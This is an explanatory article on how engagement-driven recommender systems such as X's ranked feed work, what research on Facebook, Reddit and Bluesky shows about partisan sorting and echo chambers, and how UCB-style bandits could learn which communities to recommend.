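# How engagement-driven recommender systems can sort users into partisan communities and shape who speaks

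## What engagement-driven recommenders do, and the claim about partisan communities

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, accounts or communities to show each user of an online platform. Large social platforms need such systems because they hold far more material than anyone could read. Companies usually tune them to increase engagement, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time that the platform records. Much engagement is silent, as when a person scrolls for an hour without writing anything. Participation is the kind of engagement in which a user says something in public.

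Critics have long suspected engagement-driven recommenders of dividing people politically. One version of this suspicion concerns communities more than single posts. If a recommender is rewarded when users participate, it may learn to send people with different politics to different communities, and the people they find there may affect who speaks and who stays silent. Sarkar and Hadfield model this idea mathematically in *Rational Silence and False Polarization* (March 2026). Whether this idea is right depends first on what the recommender computes.

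### From predicted actions to a ranked feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to the documentation for its May release (X, 2026), the software gathers candidate posts from two main sources when a user opens the feed. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. It converts the user's past activity and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

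A neural network then takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Posts with higher scores appear nearer the top. X's engineers have removed every hand-designed indicator of relevance, so the network must predict what suits a user from past behaviour.

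The weights determine which kinds of activity the feed favours, and X has not always disclosed them. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that all 30 ranking weights in the code X released in 2025 defaulted to zero, because X kept the working values out of the release. X published working values on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, and the table shows a selection.

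| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Sending it in a direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

In an invented example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. If only likes and replies count, A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.10. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.17. B ranks higher even though the user is less than half as likely to like it. If there is also a one-in-2,000 chance that the user reports B, that lowers its score by 0.117 to 0.053, below A's.

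The weights multiply the probabilities that one particular viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have done. After the release, some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a comment to the code to correct this. Reports are also, on average, more than a thousand times less probable than likes, as Antipov explains, so without a very large weight they would hardly affect the score. For the same reason, a weight of 5 for replies and 0.5 for likes does not mean that replies contribute ten times as much to a typical score.

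*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an English walk-through of the same code, describes the adjustments around this sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. When two people follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20, so the feed favours friends' posts that the user will probably answer. The software selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35.

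Twitter was already ranking posts this way in 2023, using a weighted sum described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The weights have changed since then. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 document in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. They also point out that outsiders cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it publishes. The August figures are therefore good evidence of X's design at one date, but weaker evidence of what any given user sees today.

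### Why platforms optimise engagement, and what it leaves out

The main commercial reason to optimize for engagement is advertising. As Messing explained in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* after the 2023 release, an engaging feed keeps people logged in, and people who stay longer see more advertisements. In its results for 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lists both its ability to increase engagement and its reliance on advertising revenue among the risks to its business. Better recommendations can increase engagement quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, improvements in the recommenders raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, Meta's rival to X, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. Engagement is also easy to measure, because a platform records it for every user without asking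 them anything.

Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes software that predicts what a person is "most likely to be interested in or engage with", but people can engage with things that don't interest them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) illustrates this with a host who refills a guest's bowl. The guest may keep eating because they love the food, or because the bowl is within reach, even though they would like the host to move it. A host who watches only the bowl cannot tell which. The paper treats a person as having an impulsive self and a long-run self, and takes the long-run self's preferences as the real ones. When the impulsive self drives a user's behaviour, a platform can therefore misjudge what the user wants, however much of that behaviour it records.

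X's formula includes some signals of regret, such as the "not interested" button. But X's documentation lists a single probability for replies, so an angry reply counts the same as a friendly one. A user might prefer calm political discussion but reply most often in quarrels, and a recommender that rewards replies would then show that user more quarrels.

### Posts, accounts and communities

A recommended post takes a moment to read, but a recommended account can have a longer effect, because once the user follows it, Thunder can supply its posts on every later visit. X recommends accounts in a "who to follow" box, which is sixth in the feed according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

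When users join a community, such as a Facebook group or a Reddit forum, they see what other members write and gain those members as an audience for their own posts. They also write under rules that the community's moderators enforce. A claim about who speaks and who stays silent therefore has more to do with communities than with the order of posts in a feed.

"Community" has looser meanings too. Bekavac and Mayer report that X's SimClusters software groups some 20 million accounts into 145,000 "communities", but these are statistical clusters that users don't apply to join. In the model by Sarkar and Hadfield, communities form around viewpoint organisations, which are media outlets, influencers or advocacy groups that tell people what each side thinks. The recommender selects which organisation's content each user receives, and the users who receive it make up that organisation's community.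 A result about either kind of community may not apply to a forum with a membership list.

### Three kinds of polarisation

Issue polarisation is the distance between people's opinions on policy questions. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other political side. Two neighbours who nearly agree about taxes can still hate each other's party. False polarisation is the belief that opinions are further apart than they are.

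In a hypothetical example, ten people hold opinions on a proposed law, scored from 0 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support). The five opponents score 0.05, 0.10, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. The five supporters score 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95. The opponents average 0.27 and the supporters 0.73, a gap of 0.46.

If only the four most extreme people speak (0.05 and 0.10 on one side, 0.90 and 0.95 on the other), anyone who judges by what people say will put the two averages at 0.075 and 0.925, a gap of 0.85. Nobody has changed their mind, so issue polarisation is the same as before, and the extra 0.39 over the true gap is false polarisation. If the six moderates instead moved outwards, to 0.20 and 0.80, the true gap would widen to 0.70 and issue polarisation would rise.

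The supporter at 0.60 now has a wrong second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe. This person thinks the average opponent stands at 0.075, close to total rejection of the law, when the true figure is 0.27. The mistake might lead the supporter to dislike opponents, in which case false polarisation would have produced affective polarisation. Outsiders can make the same mistake. Sarkar and Hadfield worry about legislators who use social media to gauge public opinion, and about developers who train AI models on what people post.

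### The claim in five steps

The argument about partisan communities is a chain:

1. The platform rewards participation.
2. The algorithm learns where each user participates.
3. In doing so it sorts users by political side.
4. The sorted communities change who speaks and what members believe about others.
5. Polarisation, real or perceived, follows.

Each step can hold or fail separately, so each needs its own evidence. A feed may show a conservative mostly conservative posts without changing which communities that person joins, what they believe, or whether they ever say it aloud. The popular terms "filter bubble" (a narrowing of what a user sees, caused by personalisation) and "echo chamber" (a group whose members mostly hear and repeat views they share) tend to obscure these differences.

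X's published weights partly fit the argument that recommenders reward participation. They favour replies and quotes, especially replies between mutual followers. But the largest positive weight in the table is for copying a link, which other users can't see, and X also gives credit for each second of viewing. A platform that optimised only for viewing time would have no reason to prefer that a user join a community where they talk rather than one where they watch in silence.

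Learning where each user participates requires repeated trials with feedback. Computer scientists call choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs a multi-armed bandit problem, and one well-known method for it is upper confidence bound (UCB). X's main ranking model instead predicts actions from a user's history. X's August code does contain a bandit, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes as an optional way to test posts by little-known authors, off by default. That bandit chooses among posts, while the argument requires a system that learns about communities, or one whose choices of posts and accounts together have the same effect.

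The riskiest step in the argument is the move from learning to political sorting. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code could label each post as left, right or neutral, but no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release used the label. A recommender could separate left from right without political labels or rules if the two sides tend to reply in different places. But people may not behave that way. A user who writes mostly about football will end up among football fans of every party. Other people write most when they have an opponent to argue with, and for them a reward for participation would favour mixed company over partisan sorting.

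Even if sorting does occur, it still has to change how people behave. Sarkar and Hadfield distinguish participatory organisations, which want as many people as possible to speak, from ideological ones, which want to shift public opinion towards their own position. In their model, participatory communities hold more moderates, with moderate beliefs about both sides. Ideological communities have more extreme opinions and second-order beliefs, while the people who stay silent tend to be moderates who believe that others are extreme. But moderates also fall silent in the basic version of the model, where users meet at random and there is no recommender. A real community could therefore have many silent moderates for reasons unrelated to the recommender.

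Sarkar and Hadfield hold every private opinion fixed, so their model can produce false polarisation but not issue polarisation, whatever the recommender does. For opinions to change, a model must also let what people see or hear affect what they think, and that added assumption needs its own evidence.

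## What filter bubbles and echo chambers are, and how common they are

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and popularised it in the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Pariser asked friends to search Google for "Egypt". One friend's first page of results had prominent links about the revolution then under way there, and another's had none. Pariser concluded that personalisation was hiding things from people without their knowledge. But when the journalist Jacob Weisberg tried political searches with five people of differing views, their results varied only slightly.

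The worry about echo chambers is older than Pariser's account of filter bubbles. As Messing recounts in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Republic.com 2.0* (2007) that the internet would let people isolate themselves by choosing exactly what to see. Sunstein was concerned with people's own choices rather than the filtering by software that Pariser described. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) points out that both concerns involve the same outcome, a politically uniform diet of information. That may be why people often use the two terms interchangeably.

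### Definitions

In a filter bubble, personalisation narrows what a user sees. To show that one exists, a researcher has to compare the user's feed with what the same user would have seen without personalisation.

An echo chamber can have any cause. A recommender may have brought its like-minded members together, they may be old friends, or a moderator may have banned everyone who disagreed. Some scholars include more than shared views in their definitions. Bruns, quoted in *Echo chamber detection and analysis*, requires that members connect with each other "to the exclusion of outsiders". Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2021), in *The echo chamber effect on social media*, require that repeated contact with like-minded people reinforces members' opinions. Their definition therefore includes an effect on belief, although their data cover only people's leanings and contacts.

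Partisan sorting is the division of users among communities or sources according to political side. It needs neither personalisation nor any political talk.

Researchers use different records to study filter bubbles, echo chambers and partisan sorting, and none of these records shows what people believe. Identifying a filter bubble requires records of what appears on a user's screen. Identifying an echo chamber also requires records of interaction, such as who replies to whom. Partisan sorting is visible in which communities people join or which sources they read.

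### Three test cases

Suppose a user replies most often to opponents who infuriate them, so a recommender fills their feed with those opponents' posts. The user may be in an unusual kind of filter bubble, because personalisation has reduced the other side to its most provocative members. But they are not in an echo chamber, because most of what they see is disagreement. A researcher who counted posts from each party would classify the feed as diverse.

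The choice between replies and reposts would matter here too, because people often reply to opponents but seldom repost them approvingly. *Echo Chamber Effect in Rumor Rebuttal Discussions About COVID-19 in China* found that on Weibo, a Chinese platform, reposting promoted polarisation while commenting helped build consensus.

Partisan sorting can happen without a filter bubble. For example, the members of a politically uniform forum might all have found it by typing its name into a search box, so no recommender chose anything for them. Whether such a forum is also an echo chamber depends on what its members discuss. *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (Waller and Anderson, 2020) gives the example of r/LesbianGamers, a Reddit forum about video games. Its users overlap heavily with those of left-wing forums, but it scores low on the paper's measure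 of how political a community is.

In the last case, a feed mixes both sides evenly but its reader clicks on only one. Segregation would be complete if measured by clicks but absent if measured by exposure. The reader still sees the other side's headlines, which carry some of its message. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, found that Facebook users share articles along political lines even without clicking on them, which suggests that headlines alone convey an article's slant. If the recommender learns from the clicks and drops the side the reader ignores, the reader will soon be in a filter bubble.

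### How researchers measure segregation

The best-known index for news comes from the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2011). For each source, the researcher works out what share of its visits come from conservatives. The index is then a difference between two averages:

segregation = average conservative share at the sources conservatives visit − average conservative share at the sources liberals visit

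It is 0 if both sides visit the same sources in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no source in common.

A small example, adapted from a diagram by Green and colleagues, has two liberals, two conservatives and three newspapers. Each liberal reads one article in the left-wing paper and one in the neutral paper. Each conservative reads one in the right-wing paper and one in the neutral paper. The conservative share of visits is 0 at the left-wing paper, 0.5 at the neutral one and 1 at the right-wing one. The average conservative share is therefore (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 for the papers conservatives read and (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 for the papers liberals read. The index is the difference between these averages, 0.5.

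But suppose the liberals and the conservatives read different articles in the neutral paper, one attacking a tax cut and one praising it. Counting the same reading by article instead of by outlet gives an index of 1, because the two groups have read no articles in common. Green and colleagues call this pattern a curation bubble. People share stories that suit their views from many outlets with their followers, and an outlet can look moderate because its left-wing and right-wing audiences cancel out.

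Counting by article, however, can overstate differences in what the two sides read. If the neutral paper had published one news-agency report at two web addresses, and each side had read a different copy, the index would still be 1 although everyone had read the same words. Braghieri and colleagues therefore measure content. They had experts rate articles from left to right, trained a language model on 3,033 of the ratings, and used it to score about a million articles. Their polarisation index is the average slant of what Republicans read minus the average slant of what Democrats read, divided by the width of the scale. In the news-agency example, this index would be zero because both copies have the same slant.

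To study conversations, researchers usually draw a network in which each user is a point and each reply, repost or follow is a link. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, reserves "echo chamber" for networks in which people's opinions correlate strongly with those of the users they are linked to. A network can also split into tight clusters for reasons unrelated to opinion, such as hobbies or home towns. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), a modelling paper, similarly distinguishes between agreement among linked users, division of the network and polarisation of the whole population. In its model, the three coincide only when the clusters are completely disconnected from each other and everyone within each cluster agrees.

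### What people see on Facebook

In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) came close to making the comparison that the definition of a filter bubble calls for. Using aggregated data on 208 million US users around the 2020 election, they compared three sets of political news: what users could have seen in their feeds, what the ranked feed showed them, and what they engaged with. Ideological segregation was high and rose from each set to the next. A substantial part of the news was read only by conservatives, with no equivalent for liberals.

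The data cover links that users shared more than 100 times, and leave out political statements, images and videos. Lazer told Northeastern Global News that news from pages and groups was much more segregated than news from friends (*Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*). Lazer suggested that people keep friends they disagree with but choose pages that match their preferences.

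The rise in segregation between what users could have seen and what they did see looks like a filter bubble. Messing disputed this in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). The rise appears when the data are grouped by website, so that everything on YouTube counts as one source. When the data are grouped by individual web page, segregation is higher at every stage, and ranking makes no meaningful difference to it. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure combines opposite effects, since ranking made news from friends and pages more segregated and news from groups much less segregated. They added that, with either grouping, the audiences of individual stories moved closer to the two political extremes after ranking.

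Messing has the stronger argument about the average, since González-Bailón and colleagues themselves warn that counting by website understates segregation. But neither side's numbers isolate the full effect of personalisation, because what users could have seen already depended on the friends, pages and groups that Facebook had recommended to them earlier.

In 2020, like-minded sources were common on Facebook, but the typical user was not sealed off from opponents. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary by a research centre that took part in the same project. The rest came from sources that leaned neither way. The study behind these figures, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, scored pages and groups by the average politics of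 their users. It classified sources rather than the content of their posts, so a like-minded cousin's holiday photographs count towards the 50.4%.

Braghieri and colleagues published their results in July 2026, based on data from 2019. Their index for Facebook changes a good deal depending on how they calculate it.

| How the index is calculated | Polarisation index |
|---|---|
| Articles clicked, each with its own slant | 0.16 |
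| Articles clicked, each given its outlet's average slant | 0.10 |
| Articles shown in the feed, each with its own slant | 0.13 |
| Articles clicked, with Facebook's own labels for liberals and conservatives | 0.27 |

The first three rows compare registered Republicans with registered Democrats. Facebook's labels depend on the political pages a person has liked, so they tend to identify strong partisans, and the gap between strong partisans is wider. The scale runs to 1, and a value of 0.16 is 89% of the distance between the average *New York Times* article and the average Fox News article.

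The same researchers also tracked the browsing of a sample of US adults in late 2019. Getting news through social media was roughly as partisan as going straight to an outlet's homepage. The gap between Republicans and Democrats, on a scale five points wide, was 0.52 points through social media and 0.50 through homepages, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Through search engines it was only 0.10. The homepage gap arose almost entirely because the two sides visited different outlets. On social media, about 0.12 points of the gap remained when the two sides read the same outlet, although that estimate is imprecise.

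These studies describe Facebook as it was in 2019 and 2020. Facebook has since begun showing users more posts that software selects from outside their networks.

People who read partisan news may also read mainstream news. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that visitors to extreme conservative sites such as glennbeck.com were more likely than typical online readers to visit nytimes.com (cited in Campbell, Leister and colleagues, 2025, *The Polarization Paradox*). Estimates of how many people get only partisan news depend on which sources researchers count as partisan, so *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* gives a range. Its lenient rule counts a website as right-wing if it is more partisan than FoxNews.com, and its strict rule only if it is more partisan than Breitbart.com.

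Segregation does not always rise and fall with engagement. *Engagement, Content Quality and Ideology over Time on the Facebook URL Dataset* (2024) identified two moments when the ideological gap in Facebook news widened, and engagement rose after one but fell after the other.

### Whom people talk to on four platforms

Cinelli and colleagues compared Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated platform resembling Twitter. They scored each user's leaning from −1 to 1. On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, they averaged the political ratings of the news outlets the user linked to, and on Facebook they used the pages whose posts the user had liked. They compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of that user's connections.

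On Facebook and Twitter, the two were strongly correlated. On Reddit and Gab, each platform's users formed a single cluster, which leaned left on Reddit and right on Gab. The researchers also simulated rumours spreading through each network. On Facebook and Twitter, a rumour mostly reached people who shared the political leaning of the person who started it. On Reddit and Gab, the audience's leaning was much the same no matter who started the rumour.

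The results could mean that Reddit has no echo chambers, but Cinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead have been looking inside one. Their main Reddit data come from a single forum, r/politics, in 2017. If conservatives had gone to a different forum, looking only within r/politics would not reveal a split. The researchers also had political leanings for only 15% of the r/politics users and 13% of those on Gab, compared with 95% in the Twitter data on abortion.

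The Facebook result has the opposite problem. In the vaccine data, a user's leaning depends on which pages' posts they like, and two users are connected if they comment on the same post. Both measures depend on which pages a person visits, so some correlation between them was likely from the start.

### Which communities people join on Reddit

Waller and Anderson compared Reddit forums using 5.1 billion comments from 34.7 million users between 2005 and 2018, recording only where people commented and not what they wrote. They used software to place 10,006 forums in an abstract space so that forums with similar commenters were close together. They then averaged the direction from r/democrats to r/Conservative with the directions between nine similar pairs to get a left-right axis. A forum's position along this axis was its partisan score. The scores correlated strongly with the stated affiliations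 of openly partisan forums (0.92) and less strongly with how cities voted (0.39).

By this measure, Reddit was heavily sorted. The most left-wing forums held 8% of all political discussion, but people who commented in them did 44% of their political commenting there on average. For the most right-wing forums, the figures were 16% and 62%. This is consistent with the single cluster inside r/politics, because people can sort into different forums even when there is little division within each one. The comparison across forums is the relevant one for claims about which communities people join.

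The share of political comments posted in far-left and far-right forums rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016, when Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Existing users might have moved toward the extremes, or new users might have started in more partisan forums.

Waller and Anderson found that both existing users and newcomers contributed to the 2016 rise in polarization on Reddit. The rise was 2.17 times what it would have been if that year's newcomers had matched the 2015 average. Newcomers' choices therefore explain a little over half of it, although they produced only 38% of the political activity. "Newcomer" here means someone making a first political comment, so it includes people who had used Reddit for years to discuss other things. Before 2016, at most 3.3% of users moved a full standard deviation towards the partisan extremes within a year, and even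 at the peak only 11.3% did. The 2016 rise came entirely from the right, as discussion in left-wing forums became no more partisan.

All of this concerns where people comment. Someone who moves to a more partisan forum may hold the same opinions as before, and someone who visits one to argue with its members counts as a participant. Reddit used little personalised recommendation in these years, so the way users sorted themselves there is evidence of their own choices more than of filter bubbles.

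### Bluesky and sorting between platforms

By 2025, people who disliked the politics of one platform could leave it for another. In *Politics and polarization on Bluesky*, Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025) recorded activity on Bluesky, a rival to X, between December 2024 and May 2025. About 13% of the posts they classified were political. For each of ten topics, they built a network of who reposted whom and used a language model to label each user as for, against or neutral, based on up to ten posts.

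| Topic | Larger side | Neutral | Smaller side | AEI | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel–Palestine | 59% | 41% | under 1% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Trump administration | 82% | 17% | 1% | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| TikTok ban | 24% | 67% | 8% | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| US–Canada relations | 47% | 46% | 7% | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Diversity programmes | 53% | 27% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The last two columns measure division. The adaptive EI index (AEI) compares how densely people connect within groups and between them. Assortativity is the tendency of links to join people of the same group. The two measures rank topics differently, with the Trump administration more divisive than the TikTok ban by AEI but much less divisive by assortativity.

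Very unequal groups can produce such a disagreement. Suppose there were 990 opponents of Trump and 10 supporters, each ten times as likely to repost any given person on their own side as any given person on the other. An index of densities would be (10 − 1) / (10 + 1), or about 0.8, which suggests deep division. Yet around nine-tenths of the supporters' reposts would still go to opponents, because there are so many more of them. The real figures seem similar. On the Coleman index, where 0 means random mixing, opponents of Trump score 0.82 and supporters only 0.07.

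On those numbers, Trump's opponents on Bluesky may well be in an echo chamber, and his few supporters are not. The finding about supporters is fragile because Salloum and colleagues only spot-checked the labels, and the language model had trouble with sarcasm. Supporters made up only 1%, so a modest number of sarcastic opponents mislabeled as supporters could make the group look well mixed. The imbalance itself is much more reliable, since such errors could hardly turn an even split into 82 to 1.

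Salloum and colleagues also used software to find clusters from the reposts alone. In discussion of the Los Angeles wildfires, division by opinion was slight (an AEI of 0.31), but the three clusters were sharply separate, with an average AEI of 0.80. Most people in all three had the same neutral stance, so treating each cluster as a political camp would have wrongly suggested a conflict.

Bluesky as a whole resembles the single clusters that Cinelli and colleagues found on Gab and in r/politics. Salloum and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that people with different politics may now be settling on different platforms and meeting fewer opponents on each. If so, a study of one platform could find little conflict even though the wider public was as divided as ever. Testing this would require following the same people across several platforms.

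## How a UCB bandit learns which community to recommend

The Reddit users whom Waller and Anderson studied mostly found partisan forums on their own. A recommender could have sent them there too, given data on where each of them liked to talk. It can collect that data only by recommending communities and recording what happens, and some of those recommendations will be wasted.

### Arms, rewards and regret

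This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with different, unknown average payoffs and must decide which one to play with each coin. Doctors comparing treatments face the same problem, and the earliest work on it, from 1933, concerned clinical trials.

For a community recommender, each community is an arm and each recommendation is a round. The reward depends on the platform's goal. In the simulation by Sarkar and Hadfield, the reward is 1 if the user says something in public and 0 if the user stays silent. An arm's average reward is then the probability that this user will speak in that community.

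Suppose a user speaks 60% of the time when recommended community A and 40% of the time when recommended community B. The recommender starts without these rates, so it tries each community once. There is a 16% chance that the user stays silent in A and speaks in B. A recommender that always picked the community with the higher average so far would then choose B forever, because A's average would stay at 0 and B's would stay above 0.

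To discover its mistake, the recommender has to explore, which means picking an arm that looks worse to learn more about it. That arm usually is worse, so exploring tends to reduce the immediate reward. Picking the arm that looks best is called exploiting.

Researchers call the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time "regret". Each recommendation of B yields on average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 fewer comments than the best arm, so splitting 100 recommendations evenly between the two communities gives a regret of 10 comments.

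### The UCB1 rule

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple rule called UCB1, which is the one Sarkar and Hadfield use. It tries every arm once. After that, in each round t, it picks the arm with the highest score:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of times the rule has tried that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes this bonus as a form of optimism, because an arm with few tries could plausibly be better than its record.

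The bonus shrinks as n grows because an average based on more tries is more reliable. At round 100, an arm with 5 tries has a bonus of 1.36, while an arm with 50 tries has a bonus of 0.43. The ln t in the numerator slowly raises the bonus as rounds pass. If an arm went untried from round 100 to round 10,000, its bonus would rise by 41%, so the rule would eventually try it again.

Auer and his co-authors chose the size of the bonus so that an arm's score is very rarely below its true average. For any given number of tries, the chance of this happening in round t is at most 1/t⁴, or one in 10,000 in round 10. The score is therefore called an upper confidence bound.

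The same fact explains why regret grows slowly. UCB1 can pick the worse arm B over the best arm A only if at least one of three things is true: A's record is misleadingly poor, B's record is misleadingly good, or B's bonus is still more than half the gap between the true averages. Misleading records are so rare that they add only a few tries of B however long the process runs. The bonus falls below half the gap once B has had enough tries. Over T rounds, the expected number of tries of B is therefore at most

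8 ln T / gap² + 4.3

and the regret is the number of tries multiplied by the gap. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of T, ten times as many rounds add only a fixed amount to it. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that regret must grow at least this fast in the long run, so no rule can improve on logarithmic growth.

The guarantee is weak for a single user. With a gap of 0.2, the formula allows 200 ln T + 4.3 tries of B, which is more than the total number of rounds until T reaches about 1,460, so it sets no useful limit before then. Few people receive that many community recommendations. In practice, UCB1 does much better than its guarantee.

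The proof also requires each arm's average reward to stay the same whatever has happened before, which may not be true when the rewards depend on people. In Sarkar and Hadfield's simulation, what users hear changes their beliefs and therefore their readiness to speak, so the regret guarantee does not apply.

### One user and two communities

The user who speaks in A with probability 0.6 and in B with probability 0.4 shows how the rule behaves. Suppose the observed averages are exact from the start, so that luck doesn't affect the calculation.

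The recommender tries A and B once each. In round 3 both have the same bonus, 1.48, so A has the higher score, 2.08 to 1.88, and the recommender picks it. A now has two tries and B has one, so in round 4 A's bonus is 1.18 and B's is 1.67. The recommender picks B, which scores 2.07 to A's 1.78. It keeps switching between the two but gradually picks A more often. By round 100, A has about 70 tries and B about 30, which gives them nearly equal scores of 0.96 and 0.95.

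| Recommendations so far | A | B | B's share | Regret, in comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 870 | 130 | 13% | 26 |
| 10,000 | 9,690 | 310 | 3% | 62 |
| 100,000 | 99,500 | 500 | 0.5% | 100 |

These figures are rounded and come from finding the split that makes the two scores equal. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, proved that this kind of balance is a sound guide in the long run, because each arm's share settles on a predictable value. They also found that this happens extremely slowly. In 100 rounds, a real user with these habits could easily speak often enough in B to make the gap look like 0.1, which would give A about 61 recommendations instead of 70, or seldom enough to make it look like 0.3, which would give A about 78.

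Designers also choose the size of the bonus. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) treats it as an adjustable exploration rate, and the 2002 formula is one setting of that rate. Halving the bonus would raise A's share of the first 100 rounds from 70 to about 83.

A user who always speaks in A and never in B gets a much sharper split, with B receiving 6 of the first 100 recommendations and about 12 of the first 1,000. A user who always speaks in both communities, or never speaks in either, gets an even split because neither community ever has a better record. UCB1 responds to the difference in how often a user speaks in each community, not to how often they speak overall, so someone who speaks with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 gets the same 70/30 split as someone with 0.6 and 0.4.

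The same arithmetic shows how much partisan sorting UCB1 could produce from a modest difference in habits. In an example with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, liberals speak in A with probability 0.6 and in B with probability 0.4, and conservatives do the reverse. If everyone saw the two communities equally often, Gentzkow and Shapiro's segregation index, applied to where people comment, would be 0.04. Applied to what UCB1 recommends, the index is 0.16 over the first 100 rounds and 0.55 over the first 1,000.

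The sorting depends entirely on that difference in habits. If users on each side speak as often in A as in B, UCB1 shows both sides the same even mixture. A small difference also has little effect on one person. A user with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 of speaking in A and B would see A in about 560 of the first 1,000 rounds.

Some bandits can favor one of two communities that a user likes equally. Thompson sampling, the method from the 1933 work on clinical trials, draws a random plausible payoff for each arm, based on its record, and picks the arm with the highest draw. Kalvit and Zeevi showed that for a user who always speaks in both communities, every possible split of the recommendations between them is equally likely. After a recommendations of A and b of B, the chance that A comes next is (a + 1) / (a + b + 2), so an early lead tends to grow. There is about a one-in-five chance that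 one community will get at least 90% of the recommendations. Such luck could confine individuals to one community, but it would not by itself separate left from right, since it would send as many liberals to A as to B.

### More communities than anyone can try

Adding communities slows UCB1 down. In *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, Khamaru and Zhang (2024) derived a formula for how often the rule picks each arm, for any number of arms. By this formula, a user who speaks with probability 0.6 in one community and 0.4 in each of nine others would be shown the favourite in only about 15 of the first 100 recommendations and 290 of the first 1,000. UCB1 also tries every arm once before it compares any, which would take 10,006 recommendations for the forums in Waller and Anderson's map of Reddit.

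A practical recommender therefore has to guess how one person will respond from how other people have responded. Contextual bandits do this by using information about the user. The best-known version is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed at Yahoo. It describes each user by a list of numbers, x, and gives each article a score:

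score = x·θ + α √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted chance of a click, where θ holds the weights that the system learns from earlier readers of that article. The second term is the bonus, which depends on the matrix A. This matrix records what kinds of users have already seen the article, so the bonus is small for a user who resembles many of them and large for an unfamiliar kind of user. α sets how much the system explores.

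Suppose the system recommends communities instead of articles, and there are only two kinds of user. It has recommended one community 99 times to users of the first kind, and they have spoken 60 times. For a new user of that kind, the prediction is 60 / (99 + 1) = 0.60 and the bonus is α/10. The added 1 keeps the prediction close to 0 when there is little data. If the system has never recommended the community to users of the second kind, their prediction is 0 and their bonus is α. The system predicts that the new user of the first kind is likely to speak, even though they have never spoken on the platform, because similar users did.

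Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on logs of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when Yahoo was showing randomly chosen articles to some visitors. They kept only the visits where LinUCB would have picked the article that Yahoo showed. On those visits, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit with no information about users. The method is a fair way to compare algorithms on past data, but it assumes that each visit is independent of earlier ones, so it cannot show whether months of recommendations would change what people click on.

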